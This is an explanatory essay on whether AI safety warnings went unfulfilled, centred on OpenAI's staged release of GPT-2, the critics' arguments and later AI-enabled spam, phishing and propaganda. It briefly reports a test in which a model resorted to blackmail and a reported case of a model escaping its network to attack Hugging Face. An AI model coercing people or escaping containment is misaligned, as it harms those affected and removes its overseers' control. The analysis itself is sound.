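# Unfulfilled AI warnings and the case against safety experts: GPT-2, the pause letter, election deepfakes and bioweapons

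## The charge against safety experts and the ways a warning can fail

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The people whom journalists and politicians call "AI safety experts" share no licence, employer or doctrine. Some are academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Others work for non-profit groups such as the Center for AI Safety, and a few run the companies that build the most capable models. In 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected some of their starkest remarks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. Hinton warned that it could happen within our lifetimes. Amodei, Hinton and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should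 be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

People in this loose group have also warned of nearer and smaller harms, and those warnings are easier to check. Four episodes are the usual examples of unfulfilled warnings.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and misinformation. The company then released increasingly large versions over nine months, ending with the full model. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for about $20.

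In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on, and the six months passed without a catastrophe.

During 2023 and early 2024, officials and researchers warned that deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of things that did not happen) could disrupt the many national elections due in 2024. In May 2023, Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The opening remarks, published in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), listed "the proliferation of disinformation" among the consequences of slow regulation. The elections went ahead mostly without the upheaval that the strongest warnings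 had described.

Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). According to the Press Herald, Amodei feared that people could use advanced AI to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons "in as little as two years". Two years later, in July 2025, no attack of that kind was publicly known.

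### Who makes the charge, and what they cite

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, supplied the phrase that stuck. Moderating a panel at the DealBook Summit, a yearly conference of The New York Times (2024), he said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates" and that people were starting to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The participants listed in The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024) included several of these advocates, among them Jack Clark of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research.

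Roose was describing an audience's reaction, which does not show that the predictions had failed. The fact that a released model did not end the world counts against a prediction only if someone predicted that this model, or one like it by this date, would end it.

Sarah Guo, the founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, made a broader argument on the same panel. She said such fears were typical in the history of technology, and that "everything from trains to electricity" had once been seen as the end of the world. Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain and cause fits of madness, and New Yorkers did demand that companies bury their overhead wires after a lineman, John Feeks, died among them in 1889. But these were fears of local injury, and the one about the wires was correct. It is hard to find anyone with relevant knowledge who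 argued that railways or electric light would wipe out humanity. A list of feared technologies that includes only the ones that turned out well also cannot show how often fear is misplaced.

The investor Marc Andreessen had already used Guo's argument against regulation. In a June 2023 essay, he compared the worry about AI to a "moral panic" and complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia", according to Fortune (2023), which noted that AI was core to many of the start-ups he invests in. His evidence was again older technology: electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet. He did grant, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quoted at length, that a panic may start from "what may be a legitimate concern" and inflate it. Later that month he addressed regulation explicitly, telling an interviewer that the "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" and that the demands for new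 laws had grown out of it (Fortune, 2023).

The charge reached the White House when David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (the date and his role are from Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full post with approval. Sacks was attacking the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence; the post is not about any of the four episodes. He observed that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were becoming specialised. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system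 that matches people at all kinds of mental work). He named no forecaster and no date, and conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

Two months later Sacks turned from the predictions to the motives behind them. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted his accusation that Anthropic sought "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the company that lobbied for them, and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". This is the clearest example of an official using the charge to argue against regulation, although Sacks did not cite a failed warning in the quoted words.

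Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks as the senior White House policy adviser on AI, did cite one. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to some disappointment, Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He was annoyed again when one of the creators of *AI 2027* postponed the expected date in that widely read scenario, in which AI overtakes and then kills humanity within a few years. Marcus reported Krishnan's reaction with some satisfaction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and argued that Washington had built national policy around a fantasy.

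A different Krishnan, the investor and essayist Rohit Krishnan, made a more exact version of the charge in *The AI vibe shift*. Governments had written rules that apply when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model, for instance 10^26 elementary operations. Rohit Krishnan pointed out that companies had since trained models beyond this "supposed threshold of danger", some of them open for anyone to download, and that no disaster had followed. Whether this refutes anybody depends on what the threshold was for, since a legislator who requires reports on models above it has not forecast that every such model will do damage.

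Only one of these people cited an example from the usual list of unfulfilled warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from general release because it was so good at finding security holes in software, and gave it first to about 40 organisations so that they could repair their systems. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called this "mostly theater" on the All-In podcast, in the episode *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), and said that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2 when Amodei worked there.

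Sacks was on that episode too, and was more careful than the 2025 posts would suggest. Sacks asked of Anthropic, "Are they crying wolf or not?", and gave as an example of a failed alarm an Anthropic study in which a model resorted to blackmail in a test. Sacks said that the researchers prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, and that a year later nobody had seen such blackmail in ordinary use, although freely available models had become equally capable. Such an experiment shows what a model can do in a contrived situation. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds a claim about how often the behaviour will occur outside the laboratory, and Sacks added that claim ("a likely outcome") on Anthropic's behalf. On Mythos, however, Sacks judged the warning to be "more on the real side", because a model that writes better code will also find more bugs.

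The opposite claim, that the worriers have a good record, has to meet the same standard. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recanted a sceptical article from 2015. Matthews now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and so is not neutral, but the examples can be checked. At the end of 2024, Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that proved very accurate, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026; Matthews wrote that it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. These are good forecasts of progress and money, but they are weak evidence about harm, since a person can foresee how fast the models will improve and still misjudge what terrorists, voters or hackers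 will do with them.

### What a warning consists of

Most of these disputes arise because people judge whether a warning came true before they have agreed on what the warning was. It helps to consider the event, the time frame, the probability, the conditions and the speaker separately.

The event a warning predicts has to be definite enough for a stranger to check. "Deepfakes will disrupt the election" could mean that fakes circulate, that they mislead some voters, or that they change who wins, and a forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The most common mistake is to treat a claim about what AI can do as a prediction of harm. For example, the claim that AI could help someone make a virus can be true even if no one ever makes one.

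The horizon is the period within which the speaker says the harm may occur, and it is the part of a warning that critics most often shorten. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. "In as little as two years" gives an earliest date but no latest one. *AI 2027* can't be judged yet either, because 2027 has not begun, though its co-author's change of mind is good evidence of what the co-author now believes.

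People easily drop the probability when they repeat a warning. Amodei put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, so he thought it more likely, at 75% to 90%, that AI would not. Words like "could" and "may" are worse than numbers because they let the speaker claim to have been right if the event occurs and deny having been wrong if it does not.

Someone who gives a conditional warning claims that a harm is likely unless somebody takes some step, but claims nothing about what follows if somebody does. Conditions can also be unstated. A forecaster who extends a trend usually assumes that the spending behind it will continue, and ought to say so.

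Who is speaking matters for two reasons. The first is that speakers may have a financial interest in what they say. Amodei had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic by the time Axios wrote, and a reputation for building dangerously powerful machines may help to sell them. Andreessen profits if governments leave AI companies alone. Such an interest is a reason to check a statement more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the statement is true. Sacks's response to Mythos is a fair model, since he suspected Anthropic of marketing through fear but still accepted the warning on its technical merits. The second reason is that the people worried about AI disagree enormously among themselves, as Matthews notes. Attributing a prediction to "the experts" holds all of them responsible for what the boldest said, when a failed prediction should count only against the person who made it.

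The 2023 statement on extinction names an event but gives no date, probability or condition, so no outcome could count against it. For the same reason, its signatories can't cite it as evidence of foresight, whatever happens next year.

### Five verdicts

Suppose that in January a hydrologist tells a town council, "The river will flood the market square by the end of December unless you raise the levee." The predicted event is a flood in the square, the deadline is the end of December, the condition is that the levee isn't raised, and "will" implies near certainty.

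The council does nothing, the year ends, and the square has stayed dry. The hydrologist was wrong, because the flood did not happen within the stated time even though the conditions were met. Pointing to a general risk of flooding doesn't change that. If the hydrologist had given a one-in-five chance instead, a dry year would prove very little, because the forecast gave a dry year a four-in-five chance. Exposing a bad forecaster takes a run of such forecasts. Someone who announces a 20% chance on fifty occasions should see about ten floods. If the forecasts are sound and independent, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 70,000.

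If the council does nothing and the river floods the square the following March, the warning was premature. The harm was real and the hydrologist understood the river, but anyone who moved their stock out of the square for the autumn and brought it back at New Year paid for the move and still lost the stock.

In another version, the local newspaper reports in January that a scientist expects the whole town to be under water by spring. Spring comes, the town is dry, and readers laugh at the scientist. The warning they are laughing at is misdescribed, since the hydrologist spoke only of one square and of December. This verdict applies to the critics' report and does not clear the original warning, which must be judged separately on its actual wording. The hydrologist may still turn out to be wrong about the square when December comes.

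Suppose next that the council raises the levee in June. In October the river rises half a metre above the top of the old levee but stays below the top of the new one, and the square stays dry. We can say the work averted the harm because we know how high the water rose. Without that measurement, we would know only that the council spent money and no flood came, which would also have happened if the hydrologist had made up the warning.

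That last possibility is the most common in practice. The council raises the levee, the river stays low all year, and nobody learns whether the old levee would have failed, or even whether the hydrologist had good reasons. The warning is undetermined, meaning that the available evidence can neither confirm nor refute it. A warning about the current year is also undetermined in September, because three months remain. People on both sides dislike this verdict, and critics tend to say instead that the warning was wrong, while defenders tend to say that the disaster was averted.

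### Why "early" has to be earned

Of the five verdicts, "premature" is the easiest to abuse. Any failed forecast can be defended by saying that the harm is still coming, so that defence is no evidence that the forecast was right. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, describes this pattern in AGI forecasts. Ding has worked on AI since 2017 among people who say that AGI is two years off, and told an interviewer that it is "always two years away from being two years away", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*.

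The remedy is to treat a warning as "wrong" by default if its conditions were met and its deadline passed without the predicted event. The verdict should change to "premature" only when someone can identify the predicted harm or capability and say when it occurred. A much smaller event of the same kind doesn't count.

Even then, the credit shrinks as the delay grows, because many bad things happen eventually. Suppose the square floods by ordinary bad luck in one year out of 40. A flood in the year after the hydrologist's deadline had only a 2.5% chance of happening anyway, so it is evidence that the hydrologist knew something. A flood at some point in the 40 years after the deadline had a 64% chance of happening anyway.

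Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and later helped to found Anthropic, has looked back on that decision in a similar way. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark borrowed a saying from financial traders that a person can have the right idea about the future and still have little chance of getting the timing right. This defence is honest but incomplete, because a trader who is right too early can still go bankrupt.

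Critics can also judge a warning too early. In an essay written after the release of GPT-5, Rohit Krishnan noted with relief that there had been "no worldwide Pentagon hacks" by the new models. In an interview recorded on 28 July 2026 for the podcast Law, disrupted, Sriram Krishnan described an OpenAI model that had broken out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. He called it perhaps one of the first failures of containment of the kind that "people have long talked about". This was nothing like a hack of the Pentagon, and it does not vindicate anyone who had predicted a catastrophe by 2025. But an undated warning that AI systems might one day escape their developers' control and attack outsiders was still unresolved in 2025, and a critic who marked it "wrong" then would have had to retract that judgment.

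### Why a precaution is not a forecast

People can take a precaution against a harm without believing that the harm will happen, as drivers do when they fasten a seat belt. Whether a precaution was worth the trouble depends on what people knew at the time, so it can't be judged by the fact that the harm never happened.

Meteorologists have a standard way to put this, the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss that the precaution would avoid, and C the cost of taking it. Then the precaution is worth taking when

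p × L > C.

If a council faces a 2% chance of losing 100, and a precaution that costs 1 would prevent the whole loss, the precaution is worthwhile because its expected saving is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Across 100 such decisions, a council that always acts spends 100, while one that never acts can expect to lose 200. But the harm would not have occurred in about 98 of those cases, so a newspaper that counts false alarms would report that the council that always acted was wrong about 98 times.

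By the same arithmetic, a precaution can be a poor choice even if it turns out to be needed. Paying 5 to remove a 2% chance of losing 100 in a flood is a poor bargain even in a year when the flood comes, because the expected loss was only 2.

Critics can still challenge a precaution by disputing any of the three numbers. If the measure would prevent only half of the loss, L falls to 50 and the expected saving is exactly 1, which is no more than the measure costs. If the true probability is 0.5%, acting loses money. Critics of AI regulation are often arguing about C, in the form of slower innovation or losing ground to China, and that argument does not depend on any prediction having failed. The rule also gives poor guidance when L is enormous. If L is a million, a chance of one in 100,000 justifies paying 10, and if the loss is extinction, almost any measure passes. The result then depends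 on p, and there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate it. Anyone who asks for costly measures on those grounds should explain where the probability came from.

Roose's complaint also belongs in the calculation. If every alarm that comes to nothing makes people a little less likely to heed the next, that loss of attention counts against issuing a warning. If the loss is 1.5 in the example above, the total downside of the precaution rises to 2.5, which exceeds the expected saving of 2, so the council should keep quiet. A well-founded warning can therefore still do harm if the stakes are small and the audience is tired of warnings. Whether audiences do react this way, and whether they would be right to, is a separate question about evidence.

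By 2026 some officials who had dismissed the alarms were reasoning about precautions in much this way. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described White House plans to put the most capable models through safety evaluations. In the *Law, disrupted* interview, less than a month after leaving the White House, Sriram Krishnan still thought the Biden administration had been wrong to concentrate on existential risk, and ruled out any regime in which a company waits months for approval. But Krishnan wanted the people who defend power stations and banks to see a model with strong hacking abilities a few days before attackers could, and called this "a perfectly reasonable thing to do". Krishnan repeated the vice president's question about who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana that has no large security budget. An attack could mean losing the plant, while early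 access for defenders would delay a handful of companies by a few days, so Krishnan did not need to predict an attack to justify it.

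## Precaution and prediction in the withholding of GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is the oldest of the four episodes. People agree on what the company did but disagree about whether it was making a forecast or taking a precaution. A forecast of serious damage from the full model would have been wrong, since anyone has been able to download that model since November 2019 and the damage has not occurred.

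GPT-2 continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had shared and approved. Its design closely followed that of the company's earlier model, GPT, but with more than ten times the parameters and data. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Its best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model reportedly needed ten attempts to produce the story, which gives the unicorns one "distinctive horn" in the first sentence and four horns in the second.

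### What OpenAI wrote in February 2019

Seven people signed the announcement, including Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. They wrote that they could "anticipate" good uses, such as writing assistants and better translation, and could "also imagine" malicious ones. They listed four malicious uses, without dates or probabilities: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password or money).

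OpenAI published a version with 117 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped only to limit the number of organisations that could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

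None of this predicts harm from GPT-2, though two remarks in the post go further. The post claimed that text generators, together with synthetic images, audio and video, were reducing the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns. It added that the public would need to become more sceptical of what it read online, which is advice that follows from the claim about what the technology can do.

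Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, put a date on the danger. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), published on the day of the announcement, he said that the technology "could be used for disinformation or propaganda" if it matured, and that he would "give it one or two years" to do so. The two years ended in February 2021, so his statement can be tested. It also implies that Clark did not think the technology had matured yet, which is hard to reconcile with the headlines that followed.

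### How the claim lost its "may"

According to The Guardian's headline, the new text generator's creators thought it "may be too dangerous to release". By the next day the "may" had gone. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, wrote in The Independent that the software "is too dangerous to make public, its creators say". Cockburn's next sentence made the much weaker claim that OpenAI was worried about possible misuse. The article quotes the company at length, but the word "dangerous" appears neither in those quotations nor in OpenAI's announcement.

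The missing word matters because a developer who thinks a model may be too dangerous does not know whether it is. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said on the record after the story came out that they had not meant journalists to believe the company knew this model was dangerous. They were just not completely sure that it wasn't, and they were more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web still put much of the blame on OpenAI, which had sent selected journalists an embargoed email that was half about one system and half about the ethics of releasing such systems at all. Reporters merged the two halves, which a company with a policy director could have foreseen.

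The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the stronger version, that GPT-2 was "too dangerous", an "overwrought headline", but it persisted. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, The Verge's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* (2019), attributed the phrase to OpenAI itself. By June 2026, social media users were attributing it to Dario Amodei personally.

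Amodei's name is third of the seven on the announcement, so he shares responsibility for its contents, including the admission of doubt. But Clark spoke for the decision in the press coverage discussed here, and he did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release" in the remarks printed by MIT Technology Review or reproduced by The Next Web. One of the seven may have used it in another interview, and a recording would settle the matter. Until one is found, "OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release" misdescribes the warning. Attributing the statement to Amodei makes it more useful for criticizing the company he now runs, which withheld Claude Mythos, but no more accurate.

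### The argument over release

The critics of 2019 were mostly responding to what OpenAI had done, and their arguments are better than the slogan people still repeat. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalled that many academic researchers thought the company's concerns overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. They had some evidence. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had, which was a strange choice if the aim was to have experts scrutinize a possible danger.

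Others doubted that the model added anything to the problem. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether we should stop making babies. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, said that people can easily write fake news without AI. Both were right, but OpenAI was worried about scale. A program that writes lies for almost nothing can produce many more of them than people who have to be paid, or at least have to take the time to write each one.

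Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang divided technologies open to misuse into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict destructive technologies, Zhang argued, because knowing about fallout does not protect anyone from it, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know they exist. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done society little harm even though any schoolchild can use it. Zhang therefore thought OpenAI should have made GPT-2 as widely available as possible instead of withholding it. Withholding the model also kept other researchers from building on it or checking OpenAI's results, and other laboratories might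 copy the secrecy.

Zhang also argued that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse. A correction at the end of the essay weakens this argument a little, because Zhang had looked at the wrong page of outputs and the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's hand-picked stories. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay for a particularly risky deceptive technology if OpenAI committed to a release date. That position is closer to what OpenAI eventually did than the essay's title suggests.

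Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried mainly about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with invented comments against net neutrality, and the fraud was discovered because the comments followed almost the same template. A language model could word each one differently. This is a gap in the Photoshop argument, because readers who know that text can be fake may distrust any single comment but still can't tell whether a thousand people who seem to agree exist. If they distrust all the comments, the forum is no longer useful to them. Zelikman also thought it wise to practise on a case where little was at stake, before a model came along for which the decision mattered. He did not expect the secrecy to last, and guessed that somebody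 would put an equivalent model online within a few months.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, tried to work out how much protection withholding the model gave. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. With ten times the parameters, GPT-2 would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting them from Amazon at $7.34 an hour for each group of eight would cost roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double the bill. Withholding the model therefore kept it from small organisations and hobbyists but did little to stop the attacker Howard feared most, a government that wanted to interfere in another country's politics. It did give people at least a couple of months of warning. Howard compared this with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw are expected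 to help people prepare before they publish it. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" on the question of whether OpenAI should release the model.

Howard was much less reserved than OpenAI about the danger itself. He wrote that he was sure people would use the technology maliciously, and Zelikman quoted him telling The Verge that it could already fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". This is the best example critics could cite of a bold claim from February 2019 that GPT-2 did not live up to, but it came from someone outside OpenAI who was undecided about withholding the model.

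### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its decision again. In May it announced staged release, the plan people now associate with GPT-2, under which it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse after each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which reported on the whole process in November, described the small February model as the first stage. The table below lists the stages. Its last column shows how credible people in a Cornell University survey found each version's output, as an average score out of 10.

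| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done. Vanya Cohen, a member of the group, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model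 hindered countermeasures more than it hindered replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

OpenAI's tests supported Cohen only in part. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and did better than a detector built on a GPT-2 of equal capacity. The detector had to be trained on many samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May. Outside researchers could therefore work on detection without the full model, although they could not test what happened when someone retrained it on new material.

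The case for holding back the last version was thin by then. The Brown replica was public, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released still larger models since August. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. That may be a decent reason, but a delay for that purpose is no longer a precaution against misuse of GPT-2. The assessment that Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, gave MIT Technology Review in August seems about right. Huyen said the exercise was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent for later ones.

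### What the delay found

The Cornell results gave some support to the original worry. In an early test, people read GPT-2's continuations of a New York Times story, hand-picked as the best few of many attempts. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. Participants often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Because the hand-picking mattered, the researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain repeated the work with a fully automatic process, which produced the scores in the table. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points, while the next doubling added 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the largest model. By the same reasoning, most of whatever risk there was had already come with the release of the 774-million-parameter model in August.

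Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested a more malicious use of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology, as far as the researchers could measure by keywords and topics. This showed that the misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted such a tool or would gain much from it.

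Detection is harder than the 95% accuracy of OpenAI's detector suggests. The detector achieved that figure on the full model's output, using passages several hundred words long and an even mix of human and machine text. Real platforms don't have an even mix. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and it advised platforms to also use other signals, such as how many accounts share an IP address.

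OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" that GPT-2 had been misused in practice. Its staff had monitored public websites and forums where people spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who did not understand the technology well enough to do it, and this had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so the alarm may have done more to interest these people than the model did. The monitoring had an obvious gap, which the report acknowledges. Skilled criminals and intelligence services do not plan on public forums, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

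Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought", a line that neither side quotes much. OpenAI had published no timetable for these threats in February, but its staff evidently expected them too soon.

Withholding GPT-2 did not prevent the misuse. If it had, trouble should have started once the replica and then the original could be freely downloaded, but no major campaign that depended on GPT-2 has come to light. The model was too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist unless a person sorted its output. The delay did produce information, and its drawbacks were fairly small. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, regretted the applications that "tinkerers" could have built on the full model and didn't, but developers were soon using the smaller versions for code completion and writing tools.

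*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the options that some researchers still recommended four years after GPT-2. It also describes a staged release that was cut short by a leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

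### OpenAI's second thoughts in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI published a new statement on its approach to safety that partly agreed with its old critics. The company now believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive gradually. It explained that its earlier caution, as with GPT-2, had assumed AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, so that the only way to prepare was to practice on weaker systems and treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

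Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, objected publicly. In posts that Nolan quoted, he asked what part of the GPT-2 decision had rested on a belief in sudden jumps and answered, "None of it." OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which Brundage called "100% consistent" with the gradual deployment that the company now presented as a correction. He was more worried that the company was learning to treat concerns as alarmist until someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, a standard under which a developer would keep releasing models.

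The documents from 2019 are better evidence than either Brundage, who was defending his own work, or OpenAI in 2025, which had products to sell and reasons to make caution look naive. They mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified its decision in the February announcement by the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and in the May update by the need to observe each version before releasing the next. Neither reason depends on AGI arriving suddenly, or at all. Brundage's "100%" overlooks the fact that OpenAI had not announced a staged release in February, however, and the 2025 account is right that the company treated GPT-2 partly as practice. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that researchers who hoped to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that where there were none "you have to generate" them. But wanting practice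 does not require believing in a sudden jump, and the 2025 account is wrong to give that belief as OpenAI's reason.

Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof is valid regardless of who remembers 2019 correctly. A developer who waits for overwhelming evidence will skip every precaution against an unlikely but severe harm, including those that are justified under the cost-loss rule.

### What became of the four misuses

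All four items on OpenAI's list have since happened, with later and much better models.

The clearest figures are for spam. In June 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI was writing 51% of the spam caught by Barracuda's filters by that April. Among the caught emails, the share was only 14% for the more careful kind of fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Senders seemed to be using AI mainly to improve their English and get past filters. The figures measure AI's share of these emails, not how many are sent or how many people fall for them, so they don't show whether AI has increased losses.

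The best evidence on phishing comes from an experiment with 101 participants, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Of the participants who were sent a generic test message, 12% clicked on its link. The rate was 54% for messages that an AI system had personalised after researching each target online, the same as for messages written by human experts. GPT-2 could not do this. The result shows that criminals can now automate skilled work, but not how many of them have done so.

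Misleading news articles came next. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) examined a site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023. The site then published more, and survey respondents found its articles no less persuasive than before. This is close to what OpenAI had described in 2019, when it warned that disinformation could become cheaper to produce without getting worse.

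Anthropic reported in April 2025 that an operator had run more than 100 invented personas on social media for paying clients, using its Claude models to write comments and decide when each persona should like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. That summer, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers and two American politicians.

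OpenAI's list was therefore a good one, but it was undated, and OpenAI deserves only modest credit for it, since anyone thinking about cheap text would first think of spam, fraud and propaganda. The evidence of use is also stronger than the evidence of damage. Propagandists and fraudsters clearly find language models useful, but the campaigns that investigators have described mostly did familiar things at lower cost, and the flood that would "drown out all other speech" has not arrived in the form Howard described.

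Clark said that within one or two years people could use the technology for disinformation, and whether he was right depends on what he meant. If he meant that the technology would be capable of it, the forecast came true early. Kreps and McCain had found by August 2019 that readers accepted hand-picked GPT-2 articles as credible, and the Middlebury researchers had their propaganda models by November. If he meant that propagandists would actually be using it by February 2021, he was premature, since the Russian-linked site switched to AI more than two and a half years after that. The phrase "could be used" favours the first reading. But a newspaper reader in 2019 would have taken the forecast as a warning about the next election or two, and Clark, who was explaining why his company had withheld a model, can hardly have been surprised by that.

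In *GPT2 five years on*, Clark also recommended advocating a few policy ideas that would be good in any future, rather than making "a confident bet on ideas custom-designed for one specific future". He warned that governments seldom give back powers. The February 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 does rather well by that standard, because it gave no government any power and OpenAI could reverse it at any time, which it did within nine months.

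## Demand and forecast in the six-month pause letter

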